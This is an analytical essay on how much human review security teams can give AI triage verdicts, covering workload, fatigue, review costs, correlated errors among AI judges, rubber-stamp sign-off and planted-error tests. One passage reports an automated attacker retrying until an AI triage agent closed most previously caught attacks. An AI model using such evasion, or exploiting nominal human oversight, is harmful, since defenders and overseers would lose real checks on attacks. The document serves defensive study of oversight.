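Daily averages don't show the hours when a team falls behind. In *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, Gurjar and Camp (2026) analyzed 251 million intrusion-detection alerts collected over about two months from a US university network. Critical alerts averaged 5.6 a minute but peaked at 1,225. Their standard deviation was 14.3 a minute, six times what it would be if the alerts arrived independently at a steady rate. The waits in the table above are calculated on that assumption, so real waits are likely to be longer. However, these were raw alerts, and a SOC would group or filter most of them before an analyst saw any.

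An attacker can also cause a burst of alerts on purpose. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes "prevalence denial" attacks, which flood a team with harmless alerts to wear down its attention before the real intrusion.

A team with 10 spare hours over the full day can still fall behind at night, even without a burst. Suppose the running example's ten shifts are split into four in the day, four in the evening and two at night, and that escalations arrive evenly around the clock. Each eight-hour period brings 100 escalations. The two night analysts have 12 usable hours, enough for 72 reviews, so 28 escalations are still waiting in the morning. An attack escalated at the end of the night would wait about an hour and a half, even with four day analysts working through the backlog. A phishing campaign that added 60 escalations would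 add 10 hours of work, nearly the night shift's whole capacity.

Employees' ordinary work probably sets off fewer alerts at night, which would help, but many teams have very few people to put on a night shift. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock, while the most common team size is 2 to 10 people. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people after allowing for leave and sickness, so a team of ten can keep about two on duty at a time. Capita, a British outsourcing company that suffered a major breach in 2023, had one analyst per shift.

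Two common remedies are outside help and on-call staff. In his 2026 survey, Crowley notes that organizations often hand off-hours monitoring to a third party. The Army model lets the SOC call in up to ten extra analysts in any hour, within a two-week budget of 28,800 extra inspections, or 120 analyst hours at the model's pace. On-call analysts who sign AI verdicts need the same access to logs and local knowledge as the regular shift, because without it they can end up signing verdicts they have barely checked.

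### How AI changes the mix of work

AI triage tends to remove the easy alerts first, so the remaining reviews take longer on average. Suppose nine alerts in ten take 3 minutes to review and the tenth takes 15, for an average of 4.2 minutes. If the AI handles the nine easy ones without human review, the average rises to 15 minutes. A manager who plans with the old average would provide less than a third of the time needed.

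Some evidence suggests that filtered queues are hard work. *SherAgent* describes an operation that each day still had hundreds of high-priority alerts after filtering and removing duplicates. In a sample of 596 alerts, most attack chains had 3 to 10 steps, and more than half of the alerts were of a kind not seen before. The study doesn't compare these alerts with those filtered out, so it can't show how much harder the work became.

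Analysts may welcome the change. One analyst at the university SOC said the AI reduced the time spent on "boring procedural tasks" and left more for analysis. This matters for keeping staff because respondents to Crowley's 2026 survey most often named meaningful work (26%) and career progression (24%) as the best way to retain people, ahead of training (16%) and money (14%).

But the result depends on whether someone has to review the alerts the AI closes. If not, analysts can spend more of the day on investigations. If someone has to sign off on all 2,700, the team gains a large new monitoring job in which almost every answer is "agree". The university study can't show how that job affects people, because its analysts used the AI by choice.

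### Fatigue and burnout

When attacks are rare, reviewers are less likely to call anything suspicious, even when they are fresh. Long periods of monitoring may also cause a gradual loss of attention, known as the vigilance decrement.

Guidetti and colleagues found only three laboratory tasks that simulated this for network defense. In the first, by McIntire and colleagues, 20 military and civilian participants each completed four 40-minute sessions. They watched for three memorized combinations of internet address and port while checking whether a traffic graph crossed a red line. Their performance began to decline in under 20 minutes.

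The laboratory task was much simpler than reviewing an AI verdict and required no security training. An analyst who opens logs and writes reasons is also more active than someone waiting for a line to cross a threshold. Signing off hundreds of nearly identical closures probably resembles that task more than investigating an escalation does.

The same three researchers later built a more realistic simulation with three screens, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023). Performance improved over time when the workload stayed at its maximum, perhaps because people were still learning the task, but declined when the workload kept rising from its minimum to its maximum. The decline can't be attributed to fatigue alone, since the task was also getting harder. Still, these results are a reason to worry more about surges than about a steady, busy shift.

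The Cloud Security Alliance's experiment offers some evidence that AI helps analysts stay thorough. Thoroughness fell less between the two cases in the AI group than in the manual group. In the analysts' notes, the average description of investigation steps shrank by 27% in the manual group but grew by 7% in the AI group. Conclusions shrank by 20% in the manual group and 14% in the AI group.

The alliance presents these declines as fatigue, but each person worked only two cases, and the second concerned a different system, which may explain some of the decline. Longer notes are also weak evidence of attention when the analyst can draw on AI text. The experiment supports using AI to help with investigations, but it didn't test analysts approving AI closures for hours.

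Burnout develops over months, so short experiments can't measure it. Guidetti and colleagues cite work by Chappelle and colleagues on active-duty US cyber defenders, who averaged 51 hours a week in shifts of about 10.5 hours with very few breaks, and reported clinically significant stress and burnout. Long hours and military service could explain much of this, so the work doesn't show that monitoring caused the stress and burnout. Turnover figures are also hard to interpret. According to a figure cited by Casoria and colleagues, 70% of analysts with under five years' experience leave within three years, while Crowley's 2025 survey found that SOC staff most commonly stay three to five years.

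None of this research gives a safe number of closure reviews per hour. A cautious team could limit closure review to blocks of 20 or 30 minutes and rotate people between it and investigation. Rotation may itself reduce attention, since Guidetti and colleagues cite many studies in which a change of workload did so. A team can check whether its schedule helps by comparing how many errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

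### Does AI free enough time for careful review?

A common answer to the shortage of hours is that AI saves analysts enough time on investigations that they can check its work. This is plausible for escalations. If AI cuts an investigation from 15 minutes to 10, the team in the running example saves 25 hours a day across 300 alerts.

Spread over 2,700 closures, those 25 hours come to 33 seconds each. AI can't save more time than people were spending. Ten shifts provide 60 hours, so even if the AI made every escalation take no time at all, the team would have 80 seconds per closure. The team didn't have time for a five-minute look at every alert before AI arrived, and the time AI saves can't make that possible.

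Most of the measured savings also come from not reviewing closures. Bono estimates that analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute under resolve-benign. He attributes 83% of the gain to that arrangement and 17% to the AI's verdicts and explanations. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper reports the underlying time data inconsistently.

Casoria and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an economic model that counts the time people spend validating and redoing AI output. Most of the deployments they simulated lost money. With the most accurate AI models and little uncertainty about their performance, an organization could justify an initial investment of about 10% of its baseline operating costs. Eliminating the cost of redoing the AI's mistakes raised this to 20%, while full autonomy raised it to 80–90%. These results depend on assumed inputs,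 but they show why an organization that justifies its investment by assuming full autonomy can't also afford to have a person check everything.

For the running example's team to spend 10 minutes on each escalation and five on each closure, while keeping 15% of its time free, one of two things would have to be true:

- The team receives about 560 alerts a day instead of 3,000, with the same share escalated.
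- The team has 54 analyst shifts a day instead of ten.

Hiring on that scale is unlikely. The security leaders in Crowley's 2026 survey named headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff as the main constraints on funding their priorities. Teams also need any time AI frees for alerts they currently leave uninvestigated. Fuchs cites a finding that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with their alerts, and says many organizations leave nearly half uninvestigated. The Prophet survey puts the average at 28%. In the same survey, 56% of respondents gave doing more with the same team as a reason to adopt AI.

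The argument for checking every closure is much stronger for smaller organizations. With 100 alerts a day, roughly the median in Prophet's survey, and the same 10% escalated, reviewing everything at these speeds takes about nine hours. One analyst on each of three daily shifts provides 18 usable hours, so the team could check every closure with half its time left over.

At 3,000 alerts a day, a team can carefully review only some closures. If it keeps 15% of its time free and spends five minutes on each review, it can check 312 closures, or about 12% of them, when escalations take five minutes each. That falls to 132 closures when escalations take eight minutes and 12 closures when they take 10.

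## Choosing which AI verdicts a person must sign

A team that can't carefully check every alert the AI closes has to choose which closures need a signature. Escalated alerts need a person anyway, because someone has to act on them.

### Approving every closure

In *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, Asplund interviewed the security chief of a Fortune 500 company that uses agents to spot duplicate alerts and false positives. The company's staff make the final decision on every closure. The security chief worries more about wrong decisions than about data exposure or downtime, and wants to keep the human check until the company has "more historical data and confidence in the system". Dropzone AI, although it sells automation, describes a similar path in which most organizations start by approving everything and later let the AI close the alert types they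 understand well.

The best argument for this arrangement is that each signature also records an analyst's judgment, which the team can compare with the AI's verdict. A team that lets the AI close alerts from the first day has far fewer of these judgments.

Those records are only as reliable as the reviews behind them. At Elastic, an analyst closes each case, and the company instructs one of its agents to treat the analyst's closure reason as the truth when it studies past cases. Each AI summary opens with a line or two written for "an analyst who has 5 seconds". Spending five seconds on each of the running example's 2,700 closures would take less than four hours a day, and the team could probably find that time. But an analyst who stops after five seconds is mostly copying the AI's answer into the record, and if that answer is wrong, the AI may later treat it as correct.

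### Leaving harmless verdicts to the AI

Bono argues for resolve-benign, which leaves these closures without human review. In the phishing trial, seeing a wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss the attack, so Bono sees little benefit in showing them emails with that verdict. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organizations, and that one hospital network saves nearly 200 hours a month by leaving such alerts to the agent. At $60 an hour, the network would save nearly $12,000 a month.

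The trial doesn't establish Bono's conclusion, though it may be right for many teams. Analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught 54% of them. Without review, every wrong closure stands unless something else exposes the attack.

Bono also reports no statistically significant loss in the share of attacks found under resolve-benign compared with analysts who had no AI, even if the agent recognizes only 80% of attacks. The more useful comparison is with AI-assisted analysts who review the whole queue. Under resolve-benign, analysts confirm 88% of the 80% of attacks that the agent flags, so the team finds 70% of all attacks. Reviewing the remaining emails would add 54% of the other 20%, for a total of 81%.

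Whether those 11 percentage points are worth the time depends on how rare wrong closures are. In the trial, 1 in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong. At the trial's average of 50.5 seconds per email, analysts reviewing these verdicts would find one attack every 31 minutes, at a labor cost of about $31. If only 1 in 9,000 were wrong, as in the running example, they would find one every 234 hours at the same pace, at a cost of about $14,000.

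Microsoft's own phishing reports are much closer to the trial. About 12% of the emails in Bono's random sample were malicious, and Bono says that an 80% recognition rate is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. These figures imply that about 1 "not malicious" verdict in 37 is wrong, so reviewers would need roughly an hour to find each missed attack. That hour seems well spent unless the average missed phishing email does very little harm, which may well be true because the person who reported it already distrusted it. In that case, the argument for resolve-benign depends on low harm, and the reviewers' tendency to agree with the AI matters much less.

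*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) reports a simulation in which raising human review of AI-flagged alerts from 12% to 100% cut the false-alarm probability from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also cut detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection fell because the simulation assumes that analysts wrongly reject 10% of the attacks they review, and it counts every unreviewed flagged alert as a successful detection. The result isn't a reason to review fewer of the alerts the AI closes. The AI has already dismissed any attacks among those, so reviewing them can waste time but can't lower detection.

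### Signing by asset, alert type or uncertainty

Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on a Russian security site, argues that an AI should have less freedom to close investigations than to conduct them. The same suspicious activity calls for different handling on an employee's laptop, a backup server and a payment system. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes researchers and vendors who similarly want teams to rank alerts by the affected system's importance and past behavior as well as by severity.

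Requiring sign-off based on which asset is affected works only if the company knows what its systems do. Antipov points out that many companies don't know who is responsible for a given server or why new software appeared on it overnight. An intruder can also start on an unimportant laptop, where the rule would not require a signature.

A team can also choose by alert type. Microsoft lets customers select which types its agent triages, from a list that includes reported phishing emails, possible log tampering and disabled security tools. A team could reasonably let the agent triage phishing reports but keep log-tampering alerts for its analysts, since an intruder who alters logs may also remove the evidence the AI relies on.

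The security chief in Asplund's interview would automate duplicates and false positives first. But a duplicate inherits the verdict on the original alert, so one wrong verdict can close dozens of alerts. The AI should close duplicates by itself only if the original received a full investigation.

Salesforce's AI triage agent leaves cases with low confidence scores to people, and staff spot-check the automated results. Levi reports in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* that the agent agreed with human analysts on roughly 95% of historical cases. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a related safety rule that escalates a highly uncertain alert even if its estimated chance of being an attack is slightly below the normal cutoff.

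Missing evidence is a more dependable trigger for human sign-off than a low confidence score, because the AI can be confident and wrong. Ordinary software can record that a search failed or that a log stopped arriving, regardless of the AI's verdict.

### Adding a second AI check

A second AI can examine each closure for a few cents, so some teams use one before involving a person. Salesforce has several agents review the same case. In the most encouraging test, Tsegai and colleagues removed the separate Judge from AIDA, and the system's F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and wrong escalations, fell from 0.952 to 0.895. In the main experiment, however, the Judge's corrections caught no additional attacks.

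The main weakness is that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly:

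*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For these ten judges, that gives about 3.5.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied a simpler case, in which two models judge the same claims. Across pairs of 15 open-weight models, the correlation between errors was 0.25. Two models can make the same mistake while each stays consistent with itself, so a check for contradictions won't reveal it.

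Suppose the running example's team adds a second agent that also misses 5% of attack alerts. If each agent misses a share *p*, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the two agents' errors were independent, both would miss the same 0.25% of attack alerts, or about 5 a year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, both would miss the same 1.4%, or about 31 a year, and the second agent would still flag 71% of the first agent's wrong closures. The correlation estimate comes from general judging tasks, and the correlation could be higher for alerts if both agents search the same incomplete logs.

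People also have to settle disagreements between the agents. If the agents' wrong escalations are correlated to the same degree, the second agent would object to about 200 closures of harmless alerts a day. About 1 objection in 930 would concern a real attack. At five minutes each, the objections would take people nearly 17 hours a day to settle.

### When a review pays for itself

A team can compare these options with one rule. It should review a class of closures when:

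(chance that a closure is wrong) × (catch rate) × (loss avoided) > cost of a review

Dividing the cost by the first two terms gives the break-even loss, which is the smallest average loss the review must prevent to justify its cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* puts median US pay at $62.11 an hour in 2025, so $60 is a fair round figure for wages. Employers also pay for benefits, equipment and management. If these bring the full cost to $120 an hour, every break-even loss for human review doubles.

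The table assumes a 54% catch rate throughout. Sensitive closures are those involving administrator accounts and the other risky categories, which together were assumed earlier to contain half of all wrong closures.

| What people review | Share that are real attacks | Time per review | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every closure, quickly | 1 in 9,000 | 45 seconds | $12,500 |
| Every closure, more carefully | 1 in 9,000 | 5 minutes | about $83,000 |
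| Closures that a second AI disputes | 1 in 930 | 5 minutes | about $11,000 |
| Sensitive closures | 1 in 900 | 3 minutes | $5,000 |
| A riskier class | 1 in 500 | 45 seconds | about $700 |

The figure for the second AI includes $0.11 for each of the 2,700 closures it checks, which is what an AIDA investigation cost.

Which closures a person reviews matters more than the exact hourly rate. Reviewing only a class where 1 in 500 closures is wrong, instead of all closures, makes each review 18 times more valuable.

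The quick reviews are less cost-effective than they look. In the trial, analysts with AI help called 14% of the harmless "not malicious" emails malicious. If each mistake causes ten minutes of extra work, the average review costs $1.40 more, and the break-even loss for 45-second reviews rises from $12,500 to about $36,000. Reviewers can avoid this by reopening fewer alerts, but then they will probably catch fewer attacks. If the decisive evidence is missing from the AI's summary and a quick look catches only 5% of wrong closures, the break-even loss is $135,000 even without the extra work. The five-minute review would then be the better choice if it still caught 54%.

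### How much a caught attack saves

The loss avoided is by far the hardest term to estimate, partly because estimates of an intrusion's cost differ. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives a global average of $4.99 million. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 38,000 paid US cyber insurance claims and found a median of $83,000, which happens to equal the break-even loss for five-minute reviews. The top 10% of claims exceeded $920,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) used publicly recorded incidents and found a median of $603,000 and an average of $14 million.

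Verizon's figures omit uninsured losses, and Cyentia's mostly omit indirect costs. Cyentia's average is far above its median because a few enormous losses dominate the total. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites research that puts the tail index of cyber losses, *α*, at 0.6 to 0.7. The chance that a large loss exceeds an amount *x* then falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*). At an index of 0.65, losses ten times as large are only about 4.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step in size adds more to the expected loss than the one before. Without an upper limit on losses, the average would be infinite. A real company can't lose an infinite amount, but its estimated average depends heavily on the largest loss it includes in the estimate.

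A team also can't count the full cost of a breach as the loss avoided, because most wrong closures never lead to a breach. The attacker may give up, or another alert may expose the intrusion, as in nearly all the Sophos cases.

One way to keep the estimate realistic is to start with how often the company expects a serious loss. Suppose the company in the running example has revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and suffers one serious loss every ten years because the AI closed an alert wrongly and nothing else caught the attack. The AI wrongly closes about 1,100 alerts in that time. Catching one of them therefore prevents, on average, 1/1,100 of a serious loss:

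| Size of the serious loss | Where the figure comes from | Average loss avoided per catch |
|---|---|---|
| $283,000 | Verizon, median for companies with revenue over $250 million | about $260 |
| $1.8 million | Cyentia Institute, median for companies of this size | about $1,600 |
| $4.99 million | IBM, global average | about $4,600 |
| $14 million | Cyentia Institute, average for all companies | about $12,800 |
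| $61.8 million | Cyentia Institute, 95th percentile for companies of this size | about $56,000 |

On these assumptions, five-minute reviews of every closure never pay for themselves, since they would have to save $83,000 to break even. Quick reviews of every closure pay for themselves only if the serious loss is at least as large as Cyentia's average and reviewers don't reopen many harmless alerts. One serious loss every two years would multiply every result by five and could reverse these conclusions.

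The table also assumes that a catch prevents the entire loss. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) says that detection and response can cut the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000, which would make the assumption nearly true. That is probably a best case, and a reviewer who reopens the alert the next morning may save much less.

Expected loss may also be the wrong measure for the rarest disasters. Cyentia found that the top 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue. A company that might not survive such a loss has good reason to spend more on prevention than the expected loss, much as people buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout.

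### Attackers who learn what closes automatically

If people stop reviewing a class of alerts because its closures are rarely wrong, attackers may respond to the change and make wrong closures more common. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), which models the auditing of database alerts as a game, assumes that would-be violators weigh their gains against the chance of detection and change their behavior when the auditing changes.

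*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested an automated attacker that could see the AI's verdicts and try again. Of the attack cases the AI had previously caught, the attacker got 22% closed on its first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Outside attackers rarely see a verdict directly, but they may be able to guess it from whether anyone reacts.

An attacker who learns a fixed review rule knows which alerts nobody will open. A common defense is to make some of the reviews unpredictable, so that every alert has some chance of being reviewed. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) models an attacker who can see more than the defender, and looks for inspection policies that choose alerts partly at random.

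An attacker's risk of being caught by random review can be very small, however. Suppose an attacker sets off ten alerts in a class that the AI closes. If people review a random 5% of the class, there is a 40% chance that someone opens at least one of the ten, and about a 24% chance that a reviewer recognizes the attack. If they review only 0.4%, the chances fall to 4% and 2%. The team should therefore also limit how many alerts the AI may close for the same account or rule in a day, so that repeated attempts reach a person.

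### A policy for the running example

The sample policy below assumes that the team has cut the average review of an escalation from ten minutes to eight. This leaves about 11 hours a day for reviewing closures while keeping 15% of the team's time free. If escalations still take ten minutes, the team needs two more analyst shifts a day. The volumes, error rates and review times for closures are also assumptions, and the review times include following up on doubtful alerts.

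| Class | Alerts per day | What happens | Hours per day | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts the AI escalates | 300 | A person confirms or rejects each one | 40 | About 1 in 53 is an attack, and containment can disrupt work |
| Closures involving administrator accounts or critical systems | 135 | A person signs before the alert closes, after about 3 minutes | 6.8 | About 1 in 900 is wrong; break-even loss of $5,000 |
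| Other closures where a search failed or a log was missing | 40 | The AI may not close the alert; a person spends about 5 minutes on it | 3.3 | About 1 in 1,000 is wrong; break-even loss of about $9,300 |
| All other closures | 2,525 | The AI closes them, and a person checks 10 at random for 5 minutes each | 0.8 | About 1 in 23,000 is wrong; signing all of them would need a loss of about $213,000 |

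If reviewers catch 54% of the wrong closures they check, the policy would catch about 37 of the 110 wrong closures a year. Reviewing every closure for five minutes would catch about 59, but take 225 hours a day instead of 11. The policy leaves about 72 wrong closures a year uncorrected, and whoever adopts it should openly accept that number.

The case for signing the sensitive closures depends on those accounts and systems producing more than their share of serious losses. If a serious loss costs $4.99 million, IBM's average, catching an ordinary wrong closure saves about $4,600, slightly less than the $5,000 needed to cover the reviews. But if sensitive closures contain half of the wrong closures and lead to 80% of the serious losses, catching a wrong one saves about $7,300. At Cyentia's median of $1.8 million, the saving would not cover the reviews even with that concentration of losses.

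The ten random checks are meant to reveal any type of alert that the AI is badly misjudging and to ensure that people eventually see every type. They will catch almost no attacks, so measuring the miss rate requires simulated attacks. The team could also run a second AI from another developer on 135 random routine closures a day, for about $15. The two AIs would disagree on about ten of these, and those closures would be roughly ten times as likely to be wrong as the ten chosen at random. But if people reviewed only the disagreements, they would never see the mistakes that both AIs make.

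With this policy, a team can also calculate how much "historical data" should be enough to stop signing a class. If catching a wrong sensitive closure saves $7,300, a three-minute review is worthwhile as long as at least about 1 closure in 1,300 is wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that, reviewers who catch 54% of errors would need to complete about 7,300 reviews without finding one, which would take 54 days. At the assumed rate of 1 error in 900 closures, they would probably find about four errors in that time, so people would keep signing. The count should start again whenever the team changes the AI's model or instructions.

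These figures depend on the catch rate. If reviewers of sensitive closures catch only 20% of the errors, the break-even loss rises from $5,000 to $13,500. If they approve everything, no loss is large enough to justify the 6.8 hours.

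## Testing whether sign-off has become a formality

Sign-off is nominal when a reviewer records approval but would almost never correct a wrong verdict. A team can drift into this without anyone deciding to stop checking, and the signatures look the same before and after.

### What practitioners worry about

Thurner and colleagues asked SOC staff about this risk. The 25 participants, from 17 organizations, were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organization's systems to find weaknesses. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, each participant sketched an ideal workflow built around a language model and then argued against it. They also rated five risks the researchers had chosen: invented facts, bias, declining model performance, data leaks and over-reliance.

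Participants in almost all the interviews gave over-reliance the highest rating, mainly because it could let real attacks through. A different list of concerns might have changed that result, but participants had also raised their own concerns before seeing the list. Most participants blamed human factors, which the study sorts into seven groups. The last column of the table lists possible ways for a team to look for each one.

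| Human factor | How it leads to over-reliance | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust the AI more | Compare junior and senior analysts |
| Familiarization | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | Have reviewers judge some alerts without AI help |
| Normalization | Growing trust drifts into uncritical acceptance | Follow the catch rate over several months |
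| Time pressure | Accepting the AI's answer becomes a shortcut | Compare busy and quiet days |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people have less capacity to evaluate an answer | Compare the start and end of a shift |
| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be coherent | Plant errors that come with persuasive reasons |
| Identification | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI | Ask reviewers privately whose decision they think it is |

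A few participants admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. One SOC manager warned that the habit could spread. People find that a model works well in daily life, begin to trust it at work, and one day skip a review "because it's easier". They then skip more reviews, until the model makes most of the decisions without anyone noticing. The manager was describing a risk, so the account isn't evidence that this has happened.

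Participants also recommended safeguards that they mostly didn't use. Nearly all suggested letting the model look up the organization's own documents, but only one did this. Some proposed training a model further on security data, but none had done so. Human review was more common, and some described it as standing practice. Such review is hard to verify in an interview because people may overstate how thoroughly they check, so a team needs evidence from its own alert queue.

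### Why a high approval rate proves little

In the running example, 1 closure in 9,000 is wrong, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of closures. Someone who never opened an alert would approve 100%. A manager could not distinguish the two by their approval rates in a monthly report.

The difference is only slightly larger for closures involving administrator accounts and critical systems, where 1 in 900 is wrong. If ten analyst shifts share the 135 sensitive closures each day, an analyst signs off 13 or 14 per shift and sees a wrong one about once every 67 shifts, so a careful analyst could easily go three months without making a justified objection.

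A lower approval rate isn't good evidence that analysts are checking, either. Analysts in the Microsoft phishing trial approved 86% of the harmless emails that the AI had cleared. Someone who rejected 14% of closures at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 14% of the wrong ones.

Approval rates are more informative for escalated alerts. In the running example, about 52 of every 53 escalations are harmless, so an analyst who confirms nearly all of them as threats can't be checking them properly.

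### How long a signature takes

The best-documented case of mass approval comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the US insurer Cigna. The software compared each billed test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. When they didn't match, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patient files.

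According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

Cigna disputes this account. In its published reply, it says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and has medical directors review those whose codes don't match. The health-industry news site Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, adds that these claims go to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time. Cigna also points out that patients have already received the treatment, and that their doctors can appeal or resubmit the bill with a corrected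 code. It says the software only matches codes and involves no AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Most of this reply is about how many claims reach the doctors and what patients can do afterward. It gives no figure for how long a doctor spends on a claim, so it doesn't rebut the 1.2 seconds. Even with 94% of claims paid automatically, sign-off on the other 6% could still be a formality.

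No court has decided whether the reviews were real. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that three of the patients who sued never had their claims reviewed through PxDx, but the judge let part of the case continue for other patients. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that a process in which a medical director merely "pushes the button" conflicts with the insurance plan's plain language. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally has to treat the patients' allegations as true. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that both sides were still questioning witnesses and that the trial is scheduled for November 2027.

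A SOC can reach the same speed through ordinary staffing decisions. The team in the running example can end up with 1.3 seconds for each closure. Wrong closures are also harder to discover than wrong denials, because nobody appeals when an AI dismisses an attack. Patients can appeal a denial, although Cigna expected only about 5% to appeal a PxDx denial. One patient challenged Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

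A team can set a minimum plausible review time for each alert type. If reading the AI's explanation takes 27 seconds and opening and reading one original record takes another 20 seconds, an analyst who signs off in less than 47 seconds probably hasn't checked the evidence. The share of sign-offs below the minimum is more useful than the average time, which can hide fast approvals. An analyst who approves nine closures in five seconds each and investigates the tenth for eight minutes averages 52.5 seconds.

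Even a signature above the minimum doesn't guarantee a good review, as the phishing trial showed.

### Other signs in the team's records

The review tool can log whether an analyst opened any original record before signing, and whether they ran a search that the AI hadn't run. If analysts do neither before most sign-offs on an alert type, they are approving the AI's summary. But opening a record doesn't prove that the analyst read it, and some alerts contain everything the analyst needs.

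Written reasons are useful when they name a fact and its source, such as "Warsaw address is on the company's VPN list". Identical wording on hundreds of alerts is a warning sign, though analysts in the university SOC sometimes reused the AI's text while rejecting its verdict. An analyst can also ask a language model for a convincing reason. A supervisor can compare a few reasons with the activity log each week. If a reason cites the VPN list but the log has no record of the analyst opening it, the analyst probably didn't check the address.

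Changes across a shift can reveal fatigue. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation security research center CASRA, cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A SOC could compare review times and records opened in the first and last hours of a shift. The comparison should stay within one alert type, since analysts may get faster when the same harmless alert keeps returning.

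These measures can reveal that a check is missing, but not whether an existing check works. Once analysts know about the measures, they can satisfy all of them by leaving a window open for a minute and clicking on a record.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Planted errors test the result of the review directly, because the team can count how many of them the reviewers correct.

Suppose the running example's team plants 50 errors over ten days and reviewers catch 27, a catch rate of 54%. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* errors is:

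√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error here is about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, and the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, puts the share of errors caught at about 40% to 67%. The team can rule out that reviewers catch almost nothing, but it can't tell whether they miss a third of the errors or well over half. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 380 planted errors, or 76 days at five a day.

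The team should choose a pass mark before it starts, and can base it on the cost of the reviews. A three-minute review of a sensitive closure costs $3, and 1 in 900 of those closures is wrong, so the team spends $2,700 on reviews for each wrong closure. If a catch saves $7,300, as in the more favorable estimate for sensitive closures, the reviews pay for themselves only when reviewers catch at least 2,700 / 7,300, or 37%, of the wrong closures. With 50 planted errors, 26 or more catches put the whole interval above 37%, and 11 or fewer put it below. If the result falls in between, the team should plant more errors.

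The team also needs to count how many harmless closures the reviewers reopen, since reopening alerts at random would catch some planted errors too.

**Making realistic errors.** The best planted errors are simulated attacks that the AI closed by mistake, because they contain whatever misled it. These are scarce. If the AI misses 5% of attacks, the team would have to run 100 independent simulations a day to get five. Most teams will therefore have to take attacks that the AI recognized and reverse the verdict, as Bono did in the phishing trial. Reviewers probably find these errors easier to catch, so the team should report results for the two kinds separately.

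A planted attack should leave real records on the network, since a reviewer who searches for a planted login and finds nothing will quickly realize it is a test. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted errors and step in before an analyst isolates a computer because of one. That person also has to make sure reviewers don't dismiss a real attack as another test.

Planting errors changes the reviewers because they see far more errors than they otherwise would. In the running example, the AI wrongly closes 0.3 alerts a day. If people signed off on all 2,700 closures, five planted errors a day would outnumber the real ones by about 17 to 1. If the team put all five among the 135 sensitive closures, the error rate there would rise from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 27.

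People miss fewer targets when targets are common. Reviewers may therefore be more alert during the test than in normal work, and the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

The same effect could make planting errors useful in itself, because reviewers may also catch more of the real errors that resemble the planted ones while the planting continues. A team that plants errors for one month a year would get an inflated score that month and lose the benefit in the other eleven. The team could estimate the size of the effect by planting five errors a day in some months and one a day in others.

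### What airports learned from false threat images

Airports have used planted errors for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags a threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was planted. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. Adding five planted errors to 135 sensitive closures gives a rate of 3.6%, which is within that range.

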